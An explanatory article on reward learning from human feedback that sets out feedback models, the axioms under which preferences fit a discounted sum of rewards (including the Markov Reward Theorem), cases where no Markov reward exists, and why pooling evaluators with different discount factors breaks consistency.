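# Whether human evaluators can give feedback consistent with a reward function over trajectories

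## What would it mean for feedback on behaviour to fit a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a designer supplies the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In reward learning, people instead judge what the agent does, and an algorithm infers a formula from their judgements. Developers also train chatbots this way, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

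A reward function scores behaviour one step at a time, and the scores add up to a total. The method assumes that people judge behaviour in a similar way, but someone who watches a robot for a few seconds and says that the second attempt was better may or may not be doing so.

### A courier on a grid

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

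As an example, suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel on a grid of streets. The state is the cell where the courier stands, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring cell. Every move subtracts 1 from the total reward. Delivering the parcel adds 10 and ends the task, so an ordinary move has a reward of −1 and the last one a reward of +9. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always move closer to the goal". A trajectory is the full record of states and actions from start to end, and a segment is a continuous part of it.

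The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The direct route from a cell three moves away has rewards −1, −1 and +9. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, the return is 7. With γ = 0.9 it falls to 5.39, mostly because the +9 for the delivery is discounted over two steps. The examples below use the undiscounted return because it is easier to follow.

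The value of a state is the return the courier can expect from there by acting optimally, which is 10 − d for a cell d moves from the goal. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return after taking the best action available in that cell, assuming the courier acts optimally afterwards. A move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a move away has an advantage of −2 because the courier spends one move on it and another undoing it. Both moves have a reward of −1, so their advantages differ only because they lead to cells with different values.

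### Ways of asking

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback partly by how much behaviour the evaluator judges at once and partly by whether the evaluator judges it alone or against something else. Three combinations matter most for the question of adding up. The table shows the feedback an evaluator would give in each case if their judgements matched the courier's reward function perfectly.

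| Kind of feedback | What the evaluator judges | Answer in the courier's world |
|---|---|---|
| Step reward | Each move of the direct three-move route | −1, −1, +9 |
| Trajectory score | The whole route | 7 |
| Comparison | The direct route against a five-move route | The direct route is better (7 against 5) |

Step rewards are the easiest to learn from, but giving them is tedious. Scoring a whole trajectory lets the evaluator see each move in context, but the learner then has to work out which moves earned the score. A rating given on its own also has no fixed reference point, so the evaluator has to keep the scale consistent from one item to the next. In a comparison, each option serves as a reference point for the other, but each answer carries little information.

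Researchers still ask people to score whole clips. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) sorted short videos of simulated robots into quality classes and chose how many classes to use. In the instructions for a one-legged hopping robot, an immediate fall was at the bottom of the scale and several hops in a row were at the top.

Comparing segments is the more common method, and its main historical source is the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but this group made the approach work with deep neural networks. Contractors saw pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. The agents learned simulated robot tasks and Atari games even though people judged less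 than 1% of their behaviour.

Chatbots are a special case because the usual set-up treats an entire reply as a single action with a single reward and no discounting (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so there are no rewards to add up across steps. When developers model a conversation of many turns as one long task, there is again a sum over steps.

### From scores to choices

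An evaluator comparing two routes will sometimes slip, above all when the routes are close in quality. Most methods describe this with a logistic rule, which also goes by the names Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry. If routes A and B have scores G_A and G_B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B)))

β measures how reliable the evaluator is. At β = 0, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either route, and as β grows, the chance of choosing the better one approaches 100%. At β = 1, the evaluator has an 88% chance of choosing the direct route (return 7) over the five-move route (return 5), a gap of 2. A gap of 1 would give 73%, and a gap of 4 would give 98%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

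Two arguments support the logistic rule. The first assumes that the evaluator perceives each route's score with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic rule follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the second argument, showing that the rule is the least committal assumption (the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Neither argument covers inattention. Under the logistic rule, errors vanish as the gap between scores widens, but a distracted person can press the wrong key even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random.

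Fitting a reward function means using the rule to infer rewards from choices. The learning algorithm starts with estimates of the step rewards, adds them up for each segment, and computes how probable they make the recorded choices. It then adjusts the rewards to maximize that probability, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Suppose evaluators picked the direct route over the longer one in 88 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap in return is ln(88/12), or about 2. The longer route has two extra moves, so each move must have a reward of about −1.

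Two features of this calculation carry over to real systems. First, the slips were useful, because if the direct route had won all 100 comparisons, the data would show only that moves lower the score, not by how much. Second, the comparisons can't determine the delivery bonus, because both routes deliver and the 10 cancels out. Only differences in score affect the predictions, as Lambert points out for the reward models behind chatbots.

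To fit a reward function to trajectory scores, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, choose step rewards whose sum is as close as possible, in squared error, to the trajectory's rating from 1 to 10.

In each case the learner needs a feedback model, an assumed rule for how the hidden reward function leads to the visible answer. For comparisons, the model consists of the logistic curve and the score that goes into it. That score is usually a segment's partial return (the sum of the rewards inside it), though Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue for using the segment's regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones.

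### Three demands of consistency

"Consistent" feedback can mean three different things, each asking more of the evaluator than the one before.

The weakest requirement is that the evaluator's preferences contain no cycles. If an evaluator prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Fitting a reward function does not reveal the cycle. If each of the three preferences appears in 70% of the relevant comparisons, maximum likelihood assigns all three routes the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the evaluator were indifferent. Lambert lists failures of this kind among the ways measured preferences may depart from the theory, particularly in more complex settings.

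An ordering of trajectories may have no cycles and still not match any sum of step rewards. For example, an evaluator might not mind the courier crossing the market square once but object to a second crossing, other things being equal. The courier's state is only the present cell and doesn't record earlier visits, so a reward function has to give every crossing the same reward. If the first crossing doesn't lower the total, the second can't either. Adding "has already crossed" to the state would solve the problem in this case. But for a fixed set of states, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some orderings of trajectories fit no reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) connects such failures to the axioms that preferences would have to satisfy.

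The strictest requirement is that a single reward function explain step ratings, trajectory scores and comparisons. An evaluator can fail it even when their answers in each format look sensible. Suppose an evaluator gives +1 for every move towards the goal and −1 for every move away. From three cells out, the direct route totals +3. A five-move route that starts with one wrong turn gets −1 and then +4, which also totals +3. Yet when asked to compare the two, the same evaluator picks the direct route. Either the evaluator holds two standards, or the learner was wrong to read the ratings as rewards. We cannot tell which from the answers alone, so whether feedback counts as inconsistent always depends on the feedback model we assume.

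Jeon and colleagues built a general framework on this strictest demand. They treat every kind of feedback as a roughly rational choice from a set of options under a single reward function. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. Praise counts as choosing the trajectory the agent produced, and punishment as choosing the one the person had expected instead. This is useful in practice because a robot can then combine evidence from praise, corrections, comparisons and even the off switch. Metz and colleagues tested this approach with six kinds of feedback, but they simulated all six from one underlying reward function. Their evaluators therefore met the demand by construction, and the experiments did not test whether people do.

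There is some evidence that people do not give feedback consistent with a reward function. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings and rankings of the same language-model responses and found that the two formats gave contradictory preferences in about 60% of cases, for both human and AI annotators. This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts a tie in one format and a clear choice in the other as a contradiction, and human ratings were tied for 40.8% of pairs and human rankings for 30.9%. When the ratings favoured one response, the rankings agreed more often than not. Still, the annotators' explanations suggested that they valued different things under each format, which is harder to attribute to a coarse rating scale.

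### Random error and systematic departure

No evaluator meets any of these demands perfectly, and none needs to, as long as the errors don't consistently lean one way. If an evaluator misjudges close pairs sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, more comparisons bring the estimate closer to the truth. But if an evaluator reliably favours routes along the river, whatever their length, every estimate is biased the same way, and more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

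*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a bias that more labels would not remove. Suppose stress shifts the judgement in 20% of annotations and makes one style of response 15 percentage points more likely to win. A pair that should split evenly then splits 53 to 47, however many labels are collected. Correlation between evaluators is a separate problem, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the size of the shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 whose answers are mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), their estimate is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. The stress effect is still a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in RLHF data.

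We cannot distinguish the two kinds of error from agreement rates alone. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in one project on training models to follow instructions, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate could result from mistakes on close comparisons or from two groups of labellers with opposed preferences.

A majority for the "wrong" option is stronger evidence that choices don't fit a given reward function, because under the logistic rule noise can move choices towards an even split but not past it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes five volunteers who compared segments of robot behaviour with each segment's return printed above the animation. In some pairs, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. With only five people, this is more an illustration than a measurement.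 The choices also depart from the benchmark's reward function in particular, and another that penalised clumsy movement might fit them well.

Some researchers would treat even systematic errors as noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a logistic model with a fitted β approximates many known biases, and that assuming too high a β is particularly harmful. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each answer, but it cannot reverse a preference, because for any β above zero the model still predicts that the higher-scoring option will win more often than it loses.

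## When can a person's preferences be written as a discounted sum of rewards?

Economists and computer scientists have worked out which conditions preferences must meet, besides having no cycles, to match a sum of step rewards. They state these conditions as axioms, which are rules about what a person prefers that don't mention rewards or discount factors. They then prove that anyone who follows the rules ranks behaviour as if adding up discounted rewards. When an evaluator's preferences fit no reward function, the axioms help explain why.

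### One number for a whole history

Four of the axioms come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The person compares lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Here an outcome is a history, a finite run of steps. A ≽ B means the person likes lottery A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means they are indifferent between the two. The mixture pA + (1−p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

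| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The person can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The ranking has no cycles |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for p between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one |

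*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three colleagues, illustrates independence with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person obeys these four axioms exactly when some utility function u gives each history a number and the person ranks lotteries by their expected u. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Preferences between lotteries determine the relative sizes of the differences in utility. If B is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then u(B) is 70% of the way up from u(C) to u(A). Evaluators who compare robot clips never see a lottery, so the learner has to use the logistic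 rule to infer these differences from how often evaluators choose the clip they like less.

A utility for whole histories is not yet a reward function. We can always define the reward of a step t after a history h as the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to u, but each depends on everything that came before. The usual kind of reward function, called a Markov reward function, depends only on the current step.

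### A fifth axiom for adding up

To get from one to the other, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Write t·A for lottery A with step t placed in front. The idea is that the extra step shrinks every difference between futures by the same factor γ(t), a number from 0 to 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences can't mention u, so they rearrange the equation and divide by 1 + γ(t), which turns the weights into probabilities. The result is temporal γ-indifference:

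1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

This is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides whether the courier gets a pleasant route A or a miserable route B, and one of them will have an extra red light at the start. The person must not care which route has the extra red light.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward function r and a discount γ, both depending only on the step, such that the person ranks lotteries by expected u, the empty history has utility zero, and

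u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

For three steps this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃), a discounted sum in which each step's discount factor multiplies all later rewards. The preferences determine r up to multiplication by a positive constant.

To prove the theorem, we take u from the first four axioms and choose its zero point so that the empty history has utility 0. We define r(t) as the utility of the history containing only t. We then substitute a history h for A and the empty history for B in the fifth axiom. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), which is the formula above. Conversely, substituting the formula into the fifth axiom shows that the axiom holds. Bowling and colleagues have written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

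If the discount γ can vary from step to step, one formula covers the usual versions of reinforcement learning. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ = 1 throughout gives total or average reward, and γ = 0 on a final step ends an episode. For tasks that never end, one policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its expected sum is always at least as high.

The memoryless axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) is a simpler relative of the fifth axiom. It requires that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so a shared first step never changes the ranking of what comes after. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, the two are equivalent if γ(t) may be any positive number, including one above 1. The memoryless axiom states path independence as a rule about preferences, and it is easy to test on examples.

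### Watering a plant once

Suppose a household robot looks after a plant that needs water once a day, in the morning or in the evening. The owner prefers watering once to not watering, and not watering to watering twice, because too much water rots the roots. The state is only the time of day. Let a and b be the amounts that watering in the morning and in the evening, respectively, add to the discounted sum of rewards.

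- Watering only in the morning beats never, so a > 0.
- Watering only in the evening beats never, so b > 0.
- Never beats twice, so a + b < 0.

Two positive numbers can't have a negative sum, so no reward function fits these preferences. Discounting doesn't help, even if the discount depends on what the robot did in the morning. Watering in the evening has to be a gain if the robot didn't water in the morning and a loss if it did, and a discount of zero or more can't turn a gain into a loss.

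The owner's preferences are coherent. Assigning utility 1 to watering once, 0 to never watering and −1 to watering twice ranks every lottery, so the first four axioms hold. Only the fifth fails, because watering in the morning reverses the owner's ranking of the two options for the evening.

Abel and colleagues based their impossibility proof on a similar case. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between actions 1 and 2, and should take each action exactly once. The two good trajectories (1 then 2, and 2 then 1) together contain the same four step rewards as the two bad ones (1 then 1, and 2 then 2). Both pairs therefore have the same combined total, so the good trajectories can't both beat both bad ones. The same problem arises for the plant whenever watering once beats both never and twice, no matter how bad overwatering is compared with neglect.

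### Adding memory to the state

As with the courier's market square, we can fix this by adding a fact about the past to the state, here whether the soil is wet. If the soil stays wet all day, watering dry soil can have a reward of +1 and watering wet soil −2. The totals are then 1 for watering once, 0 for never watering and −1 for watering twice, which ranks them as the owner does.

The same trick works for any preferences that have a utility function, as long as we put enough of the past into the state. In the extreme case the state is the entire history, and the reward r(t; h) defined earlier becomes an ordinary reward function. But the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of moves. A courier who makes 20 moves with four options each has about 1.1 trillion possible histories. When the state is only a cell, a comparison that reveals the reward for one street is informative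 about every route that uses that street, but when each history is its own state, a comparison of two routes is informative only about those two. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A neural network might still generalise between similar histories, but this replaces the Markov assumption with an assumption about which histories are similar, which can also be wrong.

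A compromise is to include in the state only the parts of the past that affect preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, constructs states this way by merging all histories that end in the same place and leave the person with the same ranking of future plans. For the plant, that leaves two evening states, "watered" and "not watered". But the number of merged states can be infinite even when the original number is finite. The construction also requires knowing the preferences in advance, which reward learning is supposed to find out. In practice, a designer guesses what to include or trains a model to learn a summary of the past from data.

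### Constant and changing discounts

The theorem allows the discount to vary, but most reward learning uses the same γ at every step. The classic argument for a constant discount comes from *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960), which studies infinite streams of consumption without lotteries. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) reduces the core of the argument to two conditions. The notation (k, l, x) means a stream that begins with k, continues with l, and then follows x.

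Separability: (k, l, x) ≽ (m, n, x) exactly when (k, l, y) ≽ (m, n, y)

Stationarity: (k, x) ≽ (k, y) exactly when x ≽ y

Under separability, a trade-off between today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what happens from the third day on. Under stationarity, if two streams share the same first day, dropping that day and moving the rest one day earlier doesn't change which stream the person prefers. Together with some technical conditions, separability and stationarity imply that the person ranks streams by u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with a single discount factor ρ between 0 and 1. Koopmans' original axioms also implied that utility is bounded, which he hadn't intended. Bleichrodt and colleagues fixed this by restricting the streams that the person has to rank.

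Stationarity has the same form as the memoryless axiom, so separability determines whether the discount is constant or can vary. Epstein (1983) shows this in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*. He extended Koopmans' conditions to lotteries but required only that past consumption not affect preferences about the future. The result was U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), where c is today's consumption, y is the rest of the stream, and the discount B(c) is below 1 but can vary with c. Bowling and colleagues reached nearly the same formula decades later. To get a constant discount, Epstein had to add the condition that preferences about gambles on the first two periods don't depend on later consumption.

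He thought the extra condition looked mild but had severe consequences. One is that the person must be indifferent to correlation between periods. Suppose one gamble gives two good days or two bad days with equal chance, and another gives a good day then a bad day, or the reverse, with equal chance. Under constant discounting the two gambles have the same expected total, so a discounted sum cannot represent the preferences of someone who would choose the second to avoid two bad days in a row.

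Pitis uses a different example to show that preferences can satisfy plausible axioms and still not fit any constant discount. A walker follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. From the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and walking one more step first is worth 70. From the high path, going straight down to the bottom is worth 70, and walking one more step first is worth 60.

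With a fixed γ, these numbers require a reward of 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are −2 and −3, so staying forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. Both values are wrong, and they are in the wrong order, since the walker prefers the high path. Changing γ doesn't help, because staying on the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more. If each path can have its own discount, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 fit the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 fit the high path.

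Pitis starts from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. He adds three more. The person is indifferent between policies that lead to the same behaviour. A ranking of plans stays the same before and after the action that leads up to them. And the far future matters less and less. From these he derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

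where the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and then follows policy Π. The discount Γ can even exceed 1 on some steps, provided that there is discounting in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated forever, which would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such a sequence may be impossible, and that nobody should expect a chess player to evaluate playing the pawn move e4 over and over.

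He also proves that, for any constant discount γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utility of the best policy and of any one-step departure from it. A designer who only wants the best behaviour can therefore use a constant discount without loss. But that reward function may rank worse policies in the wrong order, as it does in the cliff example. This matters for reward learning because the behaviour that evaluators compare is mostly far from optimal.

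### Goals that no reward function captures

How common such failures are depends on what we want the reward function to do. A reward function can always make one particular policy the best, as long as that policy picks a definite action in each state. The designer can give 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this standard is too weak. Training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove three negative results for this stricter standard.

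If a person has several aims, each with its own reward function, a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on all of them only if that ranking amounts to a weighted sum. Judging a taxi by whichever of safety and punctuality it does worse on is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases. Whether the taxi should next improve its safety or its punctuality depends on how much of each it has achieved so far, which the current state doesn't record. Using several reward functions side by side is more flexible. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that some set of them can characterise any chosen set of deterministic policies.

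The second problem is risk. Many people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, because the second million is worth less to them than the first. Economists model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no change to the step rewards has the same effect as applying such a function. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only in zero point and unit. The proof covers trajectories that a given environment may not allow. A curved total can be possible in a tree-shaped environment, because only one path leads to each state.

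The third result concerns instructions about what an agent could do, rather than what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start". For a known street map, a designer can list all the dead ends and penalise them. The list differs on a new map, and no single reward function expresses the instruction on every map.

Abel and colleagues give a method for testing whether a reward function can express a particular task. Each comparison of two trajectories is an inequality in the unknown step rewards, like the three for the plant. A linear program then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist, in polynomial time. The method assumes that the environment is known and that the answers contain no errors. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function works for both.

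They also generated 200 random tasks for each setting, each task a set of acceptable policies, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built cases, but randomly drawn tasks are not a sample of what people want.

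### Rationality or convenience?

Transitivity is the condition that rationality most plausibly requires. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

Completeness is more doubtful. A person may be unable to rank a just outcome against a merciful one, which is different from finding them equally good. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by letting evaluators mark a pair as impossible to compare. An agent has to do something in every situation, so its designer needs a complete ranking, but this practical need doesn't show that a person without one is irrational. Continuity excludes anyone who puts safety absolutely before speed, since such a person would accept no risk of injury, however small, in return for a faster trip. The main reason to assume continuity is that it makes a single number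 enough to represent how good an outcome is.

People have long argued about independence, which goals with a budget can violate. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels with 10 litres, and plan B delivers 8 with 12 litres. The firm chooses A because B is over budget. Now suppose the firm must flip a coin each morning to decide between its chosen plan and a frugal plan C, which delivers 2 parcels with 4 litres. Mixed with C, plan A averages 3.5 parcels with 7 litres, and plan B averages 5 parcels with 8 litres. Both mixtures are within budget, so the firm now prefers the one with B. This breaks independence because mixing both plans with C in the same way reversed the firm's preference.

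A limit on average fuel use can be defended as a sensible goal, but the firm also violates a weaker principle that Bowling and colleagues find much harder to reject. The principle is that what is best after a given history should not depend on other histories that might have happened but didn't. Once the coin has landed on B, the firm burns 12 litres only because the coin might have landed on C.

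The fifth axiom is better understood as a claim that the state includes everything the person cares about, although Bowling and colleagues present it, too, as a property of rational preferences. The plant's owner violates the axiom but is hard to call irrational, and adding one fact to the state removes the violation without changing what the owner wants. Pitis justifies assumptions of this type differently, arguing that without strong ones a learner could infer almost nothing about future behaviour from past experience. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it concerns the learner's needs and not the person's rationality.

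Constant discounting is the assumption most clearly made for convenience. Becker and Boyd write in their survey of the economics of choice over time that additive utility dominated the field because it simplified the mathematics, and that researchers set its plausibility aside. The best argument for constant discounting as a rational norm is that it prevents preference reversals. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 arrives. Constant discounting rules out this reversal, but so does Pitis's changing discount, which depends on the step itself rather than on how far away the step is.

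There is also an ethical argument about discounting, which Fonseca lays out in *The Koopmans Axiomatization* for the case where each period is a generation. Without discounting, a tiny gain that lasts forever would justify starving the present generation, but discounting means that environmental damage in the distant future hardly counts. Neither worry matters much for a robot task that ends after a few minutes.

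Constant discounting describes people's actual preferences poorly. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans' model, and observed violations of it led economists to develop alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. Pitis quotes a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found "little empirical support" for discounted sums, but adds that this isn't evidence against using them as a standard for rational preferences, because people often fail to be rational.

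Bowling and colleagues defend the whole set of axioms in a similar way. Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky have documented many choices that violate expected utility, but Bowling and colleagues argue that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. This may support the idea that goals can be written as rewards, but it is less help to an algorithm that learns from evaluators. The algorithm has only their answers, so its feedback model has to describe how people actually give them.

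## Can several people's judgements, or several aims, be combined into one discounted sum?

Reward-learning datasets usually pool answers from many evaluators, and even a single evaluator may be balancing several aims. If all the evaluators or aims share a discount factor, we can combine them into one reward function by taking a weighted sum of their rewards at each step. Its return is then the same weighted sum of the individual returns. This doesn't work if the discount factors differ, even if each person satisfies every axiom in the previous section.

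### Two people with different discount factors

Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. They agree on how good each outcome is when it happens and differ only in patience. The robot gives them equal weight, so a reward that arrives after t steps counts for (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
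| Combined weight | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 | 0.359 |

The robot can either collect a reward of 1 or wait one more step and collect 1.3. If the smaller reward is available now, waiting is worth 1.3 × 0.70 = 0.91, so the robot takes the 1. If the smaller reward is three steps away, it is worth 0.427 and the larger one is worth 1.3 × 0.359 = 0.467, so the robot plans to wait. Two steps later, the smaller reward is worth 0.70 and the larger one 1.3 × 0.53 = 0.689, so the robot abandons its plan to wait.

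Neither Alice nor Bob alone would change their mind. Alice always waits, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, which is more than 1, and Bob never does, because 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is less than 1. The reversal occurs because the combined weight falls by 30% over the first step but by only 16% over the fourth. The fall slows because Bob's part of the weight shrinks quickly, leaving mostly Alice's.

Using the average discount factor, 0.7, would prevent the reversal, but the robot would sometimes overrule both of them. Suppose a change of plan adds 47 now, subtracts 140 one step later and adds 100 the step after that. Alice gains 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and Bob gains 47 − 70 + 25 = 2. With a discount factor of 0.7 the total is 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the robot rejects a change that both want. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every compromise between the discount factors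 has this problem. If a group shares one stream of consumption, a smooth collective utility function that discounts at a constant rate and respects unanimous preferences must use the discount factor of one of its members, and that member is a dictator when no two members have the same discount factor.

### Why no Markov reward function works

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a related result for Markov decision processes, in which the discount may vary from step to step. He asks for the following:

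- The preferences of each party, and the combined preferences, obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- They are also dynamically consistent (taking a step doesn't change the ranking of plans for afterwards).
- If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the combination (Pareto indifference).
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and each party can affect the result.

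The set-up also assumes that preferences about the future depend only on the current state. Pareto indifference is weaker than requiring the combination to adopt every unanimous preference. Pitis chose the weaker condition so that a designer could, for example, count a sociopath's wishes negatively.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. As in Pitis's earlier formula, the first two conditions imply that each party values a step followed by a plan at r + γV, where V is the plan's value once the step is over. The axioms and Pareto indifference also imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state.

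Now take one step and two possible plans for afterwards. Let D₁ be how much more Alice values the first plan than the second once the step is over, and let D₂ be the same for Bob. We want the robot's difference in value before the step. The reward for the step itself cancels out. If we discount each person's difference and then add, we get w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. If we add first and then apply the robot's own discount γ, we get γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two must be equal, so

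w₁(γ₁ − γ)D₁ + w₂(γ₂ − γ)D₂ = 0

If Alice is indifferent between two plans but Bob is not, then D₁ = 0, and the equation requires γ = γ₂. If only Bob is indifferent, it requires γ = γ₁. Both can hold only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor. Such plans exist because we can mix a plan Alice likes with one she dislikes and adjust the probabilities until she is indifferent between the mixture and a third plan. Bob may not be indifferent at those probabilities.

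A discount that varies from step to step solved the problem of the walker on the cliff, but it doesn't help here, because the robot would need two discounts for the same step. The conflict would disappear if there were one discount rate that everyone ought to use. Pitis leaves open whether there is.

### Procrastination and hyperbolic discounting

The parties can also be one person's competing aims. In Pitis's example, a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and a day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two discounted sums gives the following values.

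| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the numbers are the same, so the agent plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Economists have studied such reversals since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz assumed that people discount an event according to how far away it is. He showed that someone who keeps reconsidering will stick to the original plan only if they discount exponentially, meaning that the weight they give an event shrinks by a constant factor per unit of delay. Anyone else can restrict their own future choices, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, or pick the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz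 saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict with oneself, provided the person takes it into account. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* also challenges the view that a rational person must discount exponentially.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after t steps might have a weight of 1/(1 + t). Jackson and Yariv show that combining aims, each discounted at a constant rate, can produce exactly this curve. If the discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is the integral of γᵗ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + t). A person with many such aims would therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter. But uncertainty about how likely a delayed reward is to be lost can produce the same curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that someone has several aims.

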